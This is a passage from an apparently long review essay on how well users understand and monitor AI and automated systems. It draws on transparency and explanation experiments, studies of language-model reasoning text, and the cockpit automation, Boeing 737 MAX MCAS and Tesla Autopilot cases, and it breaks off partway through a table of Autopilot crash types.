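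This does not prove that people ignore an algorithm because they judge it too simple. The researchers did not assign the ratings at random and collected them after the final forecasts. Someone who had already rejected the advice might have called the algorithm too simple to justify their decision.

A second experiment, with at least 500 participants, makes this explanation less likely. Lehmann and colleagues told everyone at the start that sales fluctuated around a constant level, which gave people little reason to think an average was too simple. They also replaced the neural network with a linear regression that tested for a trend. Explaining either algorithm did not significantly change how much people relied on its advice. But individuals who thought the algorithm was too simple still relied on it less, and the plateau appeared again. Explaining the average had reduced reliance only when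 people did not know how easy the task was. The two experiments were run 16 months apart, so differences between the participants may also have contributed to the different results.

People who learned that the algorithm took an average knew exactly how simple it was. They misjudged the task, which they thought needed something more sophisticated, so the left side of the plateau curve is not evidence about underestimated complexity. If anyone in the first experiment misjudged the algorithm's complexity, it was more likely the people without an explanation. Many of them may have imagined something more elaborate than an average, although the researchers did not ask. If so, the explanation corrected an overestimate of the algorithm's complexity and made people's forecasts worse.

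The forecasting experiments measured beliefs, reliance and performance. Participants' self-ratings suggest that the explanation also improved their understanding of the AI, but only a test could confirm this. For instance, a researcher could ask how the algorithm's forecast would change if sales in the latest period had been 500 units higher. Someone who understood the average would say it would rise by 50 units. Even a perfect score would not show how well people could keep track of an AI during a changing task, because participants saw fixed sales histories and had unlimited time.

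The flat side of the curve also doesn't show that users can safely overestimate an AI's complexity, because the advice was always good and relying on it was sensible whatever participants thought of the algorithm. If the advice had been bad, participants who kept following a network they only partly understood would have done worse. The experiment could not show whether they would have noticed that the advice was bad.

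### The illusion of understanding an AI

People can also misjudge how well they understand a system even when they judge its complexity correctly. A driver may know that a car's software is very complicated and still overestimate how well they could predict what it will do.

In *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024) found that merely believing an explanation was available gave people a false sense of understanding how an algorithm worked. They attribute this to a feeling of empowerment. The effect also depended on how much people thought the explanation would help them use the algorithm more effectively. This false sense of understanding could lead people to rely on the algorithm without good reason.

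This evidence concerns beliefs and reliance, but it suggests one way awareness might suffer. People who think they already understand a system have less reason to investigate when it does something odd. If the finding extends to driving, an owner's manual that drivers never read could make them more confident about the car's software without informing them. The same might be true of a "How this works" link that an app's users never open.

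People who do study explanations can also overestimate what they have learned. Rozenblit and Keil, who named this the illusion of explanatory depth, found that people lowered their estimates of how well they understood various devices and phenomena after trying to explain them. One likely cause is that people confuse knowing the names of a system's parts with knowing how the parts work together. For example, a driver who can list a car's cameras, radar and planning software may feel they understand how the car steers.

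Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested for the illusion in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, using software that predicted whether borrowers would fall behind on loans. The software combined the votes of 100 decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the borrower. For each loan, participants saw the predicted risk and how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered it from the average of 32%. Having at least three dependants, for example, lowered one borrower's predicted risk by 7 percentage points.

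These contributions, known as Shapley values, add up to the difference between the borrower's predicted risk and the average. But they can hide how facts interact. Suppose self-employment raises the predicted risk only for people with a bad credit record. A user who sees it add 10 points for one such borrower might expect it to add 10 points for the next, whose credit record is good. The display would be correct for each borrower, but the user could still underestimate the software's complexity.

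Chromik and colleagues ran the study with 40 people under a moderator's supervision on video calls, and with 107 unsupervised online workers. Participants repeatedly rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A 4 meant that they thought they knew the relative importance of the facts the software used, and a 7 meant that they thought they also understood the interactions. The average ratings were:

| Stage | Supervised group | Online group |
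|---|---|---|
| After studying predictions with no explanations | No rating | 4.33 |
| After studying the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After trying to predict the AI's outputs | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how well they had predicted | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Explaining how the AI worked significantly lowered the ratings in the supervised group, as expected from the illusion, but the drop in the online group was small and not significant. The supervised participants spent about 11 minutes writing their explanations and the online workers about 7, so the supervised participants may have been more likely to discover gaps in their understanding. They may also have become more modest because someone was watching. The evidence that explaining an AI exposes the illusion is therefore mixed.

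In both groups, participants' ratings of their own understanding fell significantly when they saw their results on the prediction test. They had answered eight questions, such as which of five ranges a borrower's predicted risk would fall into. The supervised group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, while guessing would give about 1.9. Both groups had rated their understanding above 4 before seeing these scores, and taking the test had not by itself lowered their ratings.

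Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing awareness of the AI, because level 3 requires predicting what a system will do. But the participants worked at their own pace on a system that did not change, so the test measured their mental models rather than their awareness during a task. The low scores suggest that users would also struggle to predict this software in real use. Everyone saw the explanations before the test, so without a comparison group that never saw them, the scores can't show whether the explanations helped or hindered.

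The sham-AI, forecasting and loan experiments did not test beliefs about a language model, and the nearest recent work measured how well people think they understand the topics they ask chatbots about. Aslanov (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, reported that using ChatGPT magnified the illusion of explanatory depth, measured as the gap between people's ratings of how well they could explain something and their later ratings of the explanation they produced. *Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint on an experiment with 102 university students, likewise reports that explanations from AI increased the illusion. These students overestimated their understanding of the subject, not necessarily of the chatbot. But if people ask a chatbot how it works, a fluent answer might make them overestimate their understanding of the chatbot in the same way.

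## Experiments on showing users more of how an AI works

One way to try to correct a user's mistaken picture of an AI is to show the user more of how it works. Researchers have tested displays of a system's reasons and predictions, models with visible workings, and explanations in ordinary language. Several of these improved people's awareness of the AI or helped them use its good advice. Most did little to help people notice the AI's mistakes, and some made the mistakes harder to notice. When researchers measured perceived complexity at all, they usually measured it as effort, using workload ratings.

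### Matching what users see to the three levels of awareness

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, proposes a model with three levels of information an AI agent could show its operator, adapted from Endsley's levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed, and how uncertain these predictions are.

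Unlike Endsley's levels, these levels do not build on one another. An operator with very little time might need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasoning. Chen and colleagues also expected transparency to require effort from users, because they have to read and process the added information. They did not expect it to always increase trust. If a system is unreliable, showing this to its operators should make them trust it less.

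Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, apply the same three levels to explanations. An explanation can cover what the system did, why it did it, and what it would do next or in different circumstances. Sanneman and Shah start from what users need to know and propose a method for testing whether explanations have given them that information.

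To see how Chen and colleagues' model works for a single recommendation, imagine an AI system that schedules repairs at a waterworks:

| Level | What the engineer sees | What the engineer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and actions | Shut down pump 3 tonight and replace a bearing | Check that pump 3 is free to be shut down |
| 2. Reasoning | Vibration has risen by 40% in two weeks, and demand for water is usually lowest at night | Object that a factory has booked extra water for tonight |
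| 3. Projection | The repair will take four hours. Without it, the pump has a 70% chance of failing within a month, but the system has data on few pumps of this type | Decide whether the repair can wait until the weekend |

Unlike the AI system, the engineer knows about the factory. Without the second row, the engineer might never realise that the timing depends on an assumption that is false tonight.

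The third row mostly concerns the pump, whereas SAFE-AI's third level concerns the AI system's own behaviour, such as whether it would have recommended waiting if vibration had risen by only 20%. An engineer who knew the pump's chance of failure but not how the system behaves would be unable to predict its next recommendation.

### Effects on situation awareness

A later paper by Chen and colleagues, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), reviews three projects that used their model. In one, Selkowitz and colleagues had participants watch a simulated environment for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Each participant used four versions of the robot's display. The most basic version showed the robot's state and goal. The second added its main reason for acting, the third added its predictions,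 and the fourth added its uncertainty.

Selkowitz and colleagues tested awareness of the robot with questions like those in SAGAT. Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display included predictions than when it showed reasons without predictions. The effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores. Perception and workload did not differ between displays, and adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit.

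Predictions also improved comprehension, which is slightly surprising. Perhaps seeing the robot's prediction that it would run short of fuel helped users understand why it had chosen a shorter route. If so, designers cannot assume that each level of information improves only the matching level of awareness.

More transparent displays also improved ships' navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of a system that steers ships away from collisions and shallow water. The researchers used four levels of transparency and 16 traffic situations of varying complexity. Navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included the system's reasoning.

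Complex traffic reduced awareness and increased workload. But with enough transparency, navigators understood the system's reasoning just as well in complex traffic as in simple traffic. However, only the complexity of the task varied, while the AI stayed the same throughout. The display's design may also have contributed to the results. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* (2024), the thesis that includes this experiment, describes observing and interviewing 11 navigators to find out what they needed, then refining the display in workshops with five.

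Pilots gave a more complicated result. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, had 24 US Army aviators do four tasks at once, including answering radio calls and managing fuel. Automation could take over any task when a computer model estimated that the pilot's workload was too high. In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would step in. The researchers froze the simulation to test awareness with SAGAT. These are the averages across sessions:

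| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, from 0 to 1 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Comprehension, from 0 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Projection, from 0 to 1 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Self-rated workload, from 0 to 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 |

In Vogl and colleagues' table of averages, pilots' comprehension was better without the panel, but their projection was more than twice as good with it. Both differences were statistically significant. Vogl and colleagues nevertheless conclude that pilots did better on both without the panel, and recommend hiding it by default. They also report that the panel increased workload on a combined measure of ratings, performance and bodily signals, though pilots' own ratings hardly differed and the two performance scores that changed significantly were better with the panel. Unless the table of averages contains an error, the experiment does not support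 hiding the panel.

Pilots' comprehension depended more on whether they controlled the automation than on the panel. In half of the sessions, the system suggested taking over a task and the pilot decided. In the others, it took over by itself. Comprehension averaged 0.84 when pilots decided and 0.64 when they did not. One of the comprehension questions was which tasks had been automated, and people are more likely to remember decisions they made themselves. The result suggests that giving users a decision to make can improve their awareness of an AI without adding anything to the display.

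### Effects on decisions

Better awareness should lead to better decisions, and in some experiments more transparent displays did improve decisions. In another of the projects that Chen and colleagues reviewed, an AI planner suggested how to deploy unmanned vehicles to defend a military base. Mercado and colleagues found that students were best at accepting its good plans and rejecting its bad ones when they saw all three levels of information, and that this didn't slow their responses or increase their workload. Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface. Students again performed best with the most information, but they took longer to respond.

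A small extra detail can remove the benefit of an explanation. In the remaining project, by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy while an agent recommended changes of route. When they knew little about the alternative route, a reason such as "dense fog ahead" made them less complacent and improved their choices. When the reason also included the age of the report, as in "dense fog ahead, 1 hour", performance was about the same as with no reason. The participants may not have known how to interpret an hour-old report. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes. The reasons then had no clear benefit, and seemed to make people who were prone to complacency perform worse.

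*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a larger experiment, in which 131 students each chose between two unmanned vehicles for 200 missions. A recommender gave the right advice 75% of the time. The experiment compared a basic display with one that also showed the recommender's calculations, including its adjustments for conditions such as rain. With the fuller display, students accepted more of the right advice, decided faster and reported lower workload, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice.

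The fuller display gave students the evidence they needed to catch the recommender's mistakes. If the recommender had overlooked the rain, for example, students could have noticed that the map showed a rain symbol but the graph of the recommender's calculations did not. However, the display mostly made them more willing to agree with the recommender.

A clearer display can improve overall accuracy without improving oversight. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, of which 75 are right. If the display raises the share of right advice that people accept from 80% to 90%, they make seven or eight more good decisions. But if they still reject only half of the wrong advice, they follow 12 or 13 of the 25 wrong recommendations. A company might be pleased with the higher accuracy, but someone whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes is no better at it than before.

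Transparency can also affect people's attitudes and behaviour differently. In *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations*, Harbarth, Gößwein and colleagues (2024) gave 90 participants traffic-route problems and an AI that either did or did not give reasons for its recommendations. Giving reasons made participants less inclined to use the AI to lighten their workload, but more complacent in their actual behaviour. A questionnaire alone would have missed this complacency and given a falsely reassuring result.

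Reviewers of these experiments disagree about how much transparency helps. Several reviews cited in the unmanned-vehicle paper found that it can improve people's use of automation without slowing them down or increasing workload. But Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Ten studies with varied results leave a lot of uncertainty, so transparency may still have an effect. Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment in which 24 people used maintenance advice from a machine-learning system, and found no evidence that giving a rationale helped. According to the description of a talk by Rajabiyazdi for TorCHI, a Toronto group for human-computer interaction, different versions of transparency have had contradictory results even in similar contexts.

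These reviews are consistent with the improved awareness among navigators and robot operators, because the meta-analysis concerned performance. A user may understand a system better without performing better if the system was usually right, or if reading the display took time they needed for the task.

### Showing the situation before the recommendation

Another approach is to show users more of the situation that the AI is judging while leaving its workings hidden. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked participants to decide whether a probe should attempt to land on Mars. Only some first saw the positions of satellites, the weather and the probe's angle of entry into the atmosphere. Everyone then examined charts of a proposed landing and made a decision, which they could change after seeing the AI's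 recommendation.

Srivastava and colleagues ran the study twice, with 90 people each time. In one study the AI was always right. Participants who lacked the information about conditions initially agreed with the AI about 60% to 85% of the time, compared with 80% to 95% for those who had it. In the other study the AI was right only 60% of the time and failed in particular weather, which the researchers did not reveal to participants. Here the information significantly reduced agreement with wrong advice, which fell towards 40%. In both studies, people who had the information reported more effort and mental demand.

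This is one of the few interventions that helped people reject an AI's mistakes. It probably worked because it gave them independent grounds for a judgement, whereas a list of the AI's reasons covers only what the AI took into account. Srivastava and colleagues set out to test the effect of showing people the information before the recommendation. But the comparison group never saw the information at all, so the experiment cannot show whether the timing matters.

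Their measure of awareness is also weak. They scored shared situation awareness by how often participants initially agreed with the AI, and treated 60% agreement as ideal when the AI was right 60% of the time. But if the AI is right on six of ten landings, someone who agrees with four of the right recommendations and two of the wrong ones reaches 60% agreement while misjudging four landings. The results for wrong advice are more informative because they do not have this problem.

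### Models with visible workings

An AI can also be simple enough for users to see how it calculates every answer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this helps in experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two or eight features of each apartment, and whose calculation was either visible or hidden. The apartments were chosen so that all versions of the model gave the same predictions.

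The number of features measures the model's objective complexity, and hiding the calculation changes its apparent complexity. The researchers varied the two separately, so they could tell which affected users. They asked people to predict the model's output, which is close to level 3 awareness of the AI, but they did not measure situation awareness itself.

People who could see the two-feature model's calculation were better at predicting its output than people who could not, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. They were also less able to notice and correct the model's large mistakes.

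The researchers suggest that information overload was the cause. For example, a model might add a large sum for each bathroom and so badly overprice a tiny apartment with three of them. A user who sees only the apartment's details may notice how odd it is, but one who also sees the model's calculation may find that the sums are correct and not ask whether the price makes sense.

A person can therefore know what an AI will do without knowing when it is wrong. Someone could predict the model's price for the tiny apartment perfectly and still not notice that the price was wrong. To catch the mistake, they would also need to know something about apartments and think to use that knowledge. This fits the Mars study, in which information about the situation did help people reject wrong advice.

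### Explanations that conceal a system's limits

Most AI systems are too complex for users to follow every calculation, so designers often provide explanations in words. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) tested whether these explanations reveal a simple fault. They used AI systems that answer questions about pictures and give a reason for each answer. For half of the items, they secretly gave the system the picture in black and white, while participants saw it in colour.

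The 160 participants rated how well the system recognised colours, shapes and materials, how well it understood the scene, and how competent it was overall. Half saw only the system's answers, and the other half also saw its explanations. The researchers chose items that the systems answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in black and white. If the explanations exposed this fault, participants who saw them should have rated colour recognition particularly low.

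The explanations instead raised every rating. On the black-and-white items, the average rating for recognising colours rose from about 1.7 out of 5 without explanations to 2.2 with them, although the system had no colour information. Ratings for shapes rose from about 2.2 to 2.8. People rated colour somewhat lower than the other abilities both with and without explanations.

The explanations misled people because the systems could guess colours from context. When asked what season a picture showed, one system wrongly answered autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It could not see the green, but trees are usually green, so the explanation matched the colour version participants saw.

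In this experiment, explanations affected people's beliefs about what the system could do, which are part of their mental model of it. The experiment did not measure situation awareness or perceived complexity. Participants also saw a mix of items from several systems, with and without the fault, so they had little chance to learn how any one system behaved. Someone who used a single faulty system for a week might notice that it kept getting colours wrong. The systems were also much smaller than current language models, although a more fluent model might make the same kind of mistake harder to spot.

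### Explanations and reasoning text from language models

A language model can write an explanation of any length for any answer, right or wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, which comes from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Users do not normally see these probabilities.

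The researchers measured a calibration gap and a discrimination gap. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the model's answers and the model's own confidence. If the model's confidence averages 60% and people's averages 80%, the gap is 20 percentage points. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people's confidence and the model's confidence distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

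People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, both gaps between people's confidence and the answers' accuracy narrowed. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the size of the gaps may be different now. But the effect of length comes from how people read, and there is no obvious reason why a better model would remove it.

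This is evidence about confidence, not about perceived complexity or situation awareness. It does suggest a problem for designers who hope to improve awareness by adding text, because users may take a longer explanation as a sign that the answer is reliable and so check it less.

Many newer models also write out reasoning steps before answering. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, so it seems to be a direct source of level 2 awareness. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which steps influenced later ones. They determined the correct answers by changing the text and measuring the effect on later steps.

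Participants chose the right step only 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. On questions where participants largely agreed, the majority's answer was right 42% of the time. The text therefore gave readers a shared but usually wrong impression of how the model reasoned. These readers could easily overestimate what they had learned, like the people who felt they understood an algorithm because an explanation was available.

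Reasoning text may still be useful for other purposes. Readers can spot a false statement or an arithmetic mistake without knowing which steps influenced the answer, though Levy and colleagues did not test this. But a user who reads a coding agent's reasoning to find out why it deleted a file may identify the wrong cause.

A record kept by the surrounding software avoids part of this problem. Hildebrandt (2026), in *Governing the Transition to Action*, applies Chen and colleagues' levels and other theories to the design of a system to help air traffic controllers. Several AI agents would monitor aircraft, detect conflicts and predict what happens next. Ordinary workflow software would log which agents ran, in what order, and their inputs and outputs. The controller could inspect this log without relying on a language model's account of itself.

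Such a log should be good evidence of what the system did. It is weaker evidence of why, because some of the logged steps are calls to a language model, and the log records only their inputs and outputs. Hildebrandt describes the design but reports no experiment with controllers, so the design's effect on their awareness is unknown.

### Detail on request, adaptive detail and displays of uncertainty

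To avoid overloading users, designers could vary how much they show. They could also draw attention to the AI's limits, or make users stop and think. The evidence for these remedies is uneven:

| Remedy | Evidence on awareness | Evidence on other outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Detail on request | None | None |
| Detail adapted to the user or task | None | Indirect: the same detail had different effects on different people |
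| Showing the AI's uncertainty | No added benefit for robot operators | Mixed effects on decisions; more accurate confidence in a language model's answers |
| Checklists and delays | None | Better decisions when the AI was wrong, but users disliked them |

Showing detail on request keeps the main display simple and lets users open a fuller one. The National Academies suggest something similar for military teams, whose members could switch filters on and off to see information meant for other roles. Vogl and colleagues recommend transparency on demand for pilots, but their pilots had the panel either for a whole session or not at all, so the experiment did not test this. The main weakness is that users have to know when to ask. For example, a driver who thinks the car just follows white lines has no reason to open a screen about the vehicle in front.

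Adaptive detail removes this burden because the system selects what to show. The convoy experiments give this approach some support, since reasons helped when people knew little about the alternative route and seemed to harm people prone to complacency when they knew more. Hildebrandt's design would estimate each controller's workload and adjust the number and prominence of alerts. But an adaptive display is also more complex. If a warning disappears, the user has to work out whether the danger has passed or the software hid the warning because it estimated that the user was too busy. Researchers would need to test whether reducing overload is worth the added confusion.

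Displays that show an AI's uncertainty, a form of the "seamful" design that deliberately reveals a system's flaws, have had more testing. In the unmanned-vehicle experiment with 131 students, about half of the students on each mission saw whether the recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, meaning its advice had a 90% or 60% chance of being right. These students relied on it less when it was only somewhat confident. They rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, so overall they did no better than students who saw no confidence information.

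An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, described in the same paper, had a better result. Pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft were less likely to follow wrong advice if they could see how confident the system was at that moment. The results may differ because of how often each system was right when its confidence was low. The pilots' system was then right only 25% of the time, so a pilot who always rejected its low-confidence advice would have been right 75% of the time, assuming two options. The students' recommender was still right 60% of the time when it was less confident, so always rejecting that advice would have been right only 40% of the time. When low-confidence advice is usually right, a warning helps only if users can check the advice for themselves. Users also get no warning when the AI is confident but wrong, as when a seam of tar was mistaken for a lane marking.

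Some researchers have tried to change how users think instead of what they see. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues gave 200 people simple obstacles, such as a checklist or a delay before they could answer. When the simulated AI was wrong, people who faced these obstacles performed better than people who were given explanations. But the people who faced the obstacles disliked them, which might lead users of a consumer product to abandon it. People who already enjoyed thinking hard benefited most, so the method may be least helpful to the users who are most likely to accept an answer without checking it.

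## Accidents and failures involving behaviour users did not know about

Most experiment participants are new to the system, use it for about an hour and know that a researcher is watching. Accident and incident reports cover people who have relied on a system for months or years. Some of these users did not know about a behaviour that turned out to matter. Their mental model left out part of the system, so they underestimated its complexity.

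A system can surprise users even when they know how it behaves. The display may have obscured the change, or the user may have been looking elsewhere or have trusted the system too much to check it. Asking users beforehand how the system behaves makes it easier to tell whether ignorance or one of these other reasons caused the surprise. For example, a pilot who correctly describes a behaviour on the ground but misses it in the air does not have a false belief about it. Accident investigators rarely have such answers, so they must infer users' beliefs from their actions. Researchers did not directly measure perceived complexity, in either sense, in any of the cases below, although they did test what airline pilots believed about their automation.

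### Pilots surprised by cockpit automation

An airliner's flight management system can follow a planned route, climb, descend and control engine thrust. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how Boeing 737-300 pilots worked with this system, which was conventional automation, not AI. In an earlier survey by Wiener, about 55% of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year's experience on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. About 20% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand.

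Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots to find out what the surprises were, and received 135 replies. Pilots described 28 cases of the system changing modes without a command from them, and 38 in which they could not follow how it calculated or flew a climb or descent. Another 54 reports were about the system rejecting data because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so the replies are evidence of what kinds of surprise happen, but not of how often.

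In one report, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did not enter the new cruising altitude into the computer. At the point where the display showed the descent would begin, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 knots to 190. The pilots eventually worked out why and started the descent themselves. The computer then made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

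### How a mode changes without the pilot

Pilots change modes by pressing buttons, but the system also changes them by itself. When a climbing aircraft reaches its target altitude, for example, the system switches to holding that altitude. It also switches modes to keep the aircraft within safe limits, which is harder to anticipate.

Suppose a pilot selects "vertical speed" mode and asks for a climb of 3,000 feet per minute. The system holds that rate even if the aircraft slows down because the engines cannot sustain it. Once the airspeed moves outside its target range, the system switches to "level change" mode, which protects the airspeed by letting the rate of climb vary. The rate can then change dramatically without any action by the pilot. A pilot who still believes vertical speed mode is active is wrong about the current mode (level 1 of situation awareness) and will wrongly expect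 a climb of 3,000 feet per minute (level 3).

The new mode's name does appear on an instrument in front of the pilot. Sarter and Woods attribute such surprises partly to weak feedback of this kind, which leaves pilots to find and combine information from several displays, and partly to gaps in pilots' mental models. According to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a mode error requires both a user who loses track of the active mode and a system that interprets the same input differently in different modes. Designers can use formal analysis like Heymann and Degani's to find some of these problems before anyone uses the system.

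Sarter and Woods wanted to distinguish what pilots did not know from signals they missed, so they had 20 pilots fly a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the 737-300 for an airline, and six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route.

The pilots did much worse on a question about abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle will push the thrust levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, unless the pilot disconnects it. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step. When the researchers asked directly whether they would disconnect the automatic throttle, three of the 16 realised their mistake. Some of the others said they would have held the levers back by hand, which might have worked, but Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who did not expect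 the levers to move would think to do this. The mistake came from a gap in the pilots' knowledge, since no information was hidden from them and nobody was distracted.

In another test, which had nearly the opposite result, the researchers cut off the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway during the approach. A missing symbol is easier to overlook than a warning, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the instrument from which the indications had disappeared. These pilots missed the event itself, which is a level 1 failure, and knowing more about the system would not necessarily have helped.

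The clearest evidence that pilots underestimated the system's complexity concerns the links between its parts. Pilots gave it quick instructions through a panel of knobs and buttons, and entered the planned route through a keyboard and screen. They knew about both parts but tended to think of them as separate systems, although a setting on one could override the other. For example, a descent planned on the keyboard would not begin unless the pilot had also selected a lower altitude on the panel. There is little sign that pilots trusted the system too much, since many switched to the simpler panel when they were busy.

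### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a newer version of the same aircraft, killed 346 people: Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. In both crashes, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS was also conventional automation, not AI. It followed a few fixed rules written by engineers, which Boeing could have explained to pilots in a paragraph.

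The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the single sensor it relied on showed too steep an angle to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the stabiliser for up to about ten seconds. The pilot could interrupt and reverse this with a switch on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed too steep an angle five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again.

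Pilots' experience of earlier 737s was misleading because pulling back on the control column in those aircraft stopped the stabiliser from automatically pushing the nose down, but on the MAX it did not stop MCAS. Pilots had no way to learn this because Boeing had left MCAS out of their training and the system descriptions in their manuals. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House of Representatives' transportation committee, found that Boeing had concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots and withheld crucial information from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. One of Boeing's aims was to spare airlines the cost of simulator training.

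Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found in its final report on the Lion Air crash that a replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small.

The captain's corrections suggest that comprehension (level 2) failed first. He noticed the nose dropping and responded each time, but apparently did not know that software was lowering it in response to a false reading. Without that knowledge, the crew could not predict (level 3) that the movement would return five seconds after each correction. This order is inferred from the flight recorders, since nobody could test what the crew understood.

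Poor displays made the crew's task harder. Nothing in the cockpit identified MCAS as the cause, and the alert for disagreement between the aircraft's two angle sensors did not work. The false reading also set off a vibrating control column and warnings about speed and altitude. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to MCAS in a simulator but had not simulated the sensor fault or the other warnings it would trigger. Inattention and overtrust explain very little here, because the pilots were struggling against the software throughout.

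The Indonesian investigators also identified causes unrelated to pilots' beliefs about the software. MCAS depended on one sensor. A repair shop had probably miscalibrated the replacement sensor, and the investigators could not confirm that engineers had tested it properly after fitting it. The previous crew's notes on the aircraft's problems were incomplete. The investigators criticised how the Lion Air pilots handled the aircraft, carried out checklists and communicated.

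Ignorance of MCAS is a weaker explanation for the second crash. After the first, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for stopping repeated nose-down movements, although its order did not name MCAS. Boeing named the software in a message to airlines a few days later. The Ethiopian crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, as the instructions required, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the crash to MCAS in their 2022 report. The NTSB agreed that MCAS played a central part but objected that the investigators had written too little about the crew's actions, including their failure to reduce thrust.

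Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020 with changes to the aircraft and to pilots' training. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always hold the nose up against it with the control column. The alert for disagreeing sensors works on every MAX, the manuals describe MCAS, and pilots practise dealing with it in a simulator. In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose such safety-critical information to the FAA.

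Training corrects the pilot's mental model and the alert improves perception, but the limit on MCAS's strength may matter most because it reduces how much a pilot needs to know. Even a pilot who has forgotten the training can keep the nose up.

### Tesla Autopilot

Unlike these aircraft systems, Tesla's Autopilot uses machine learning to recognise lanes and other vehicles. Its cruise control keeps a distance from the car ahead and Autosteer keeps the car in its lane, but the driver has to supervise both at all times. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) closed an investigation by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that covered about two million cars. NHTSA concluded that Tesla did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much Autopilot would do for them, and that this led to a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected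 of the system and what it could do.

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. It set aside 489 of them for reasons such as missing data, another driver's fault or Autopilot not being in use. The remaining 467 were of three types:

| What happened | Crashes | Most likely problem with the driver's awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the car hit something that an attentive driver had time to react to | 211 | Inattention to the road |
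| The driver's own steering cancelled Autosteer and the car left the road | 111 | Mode confusion, probably with inattention |
| The car lost its grip, often on a wet road, and left the road | 145 | Using Autopilot in conditions that Tesla advised against |

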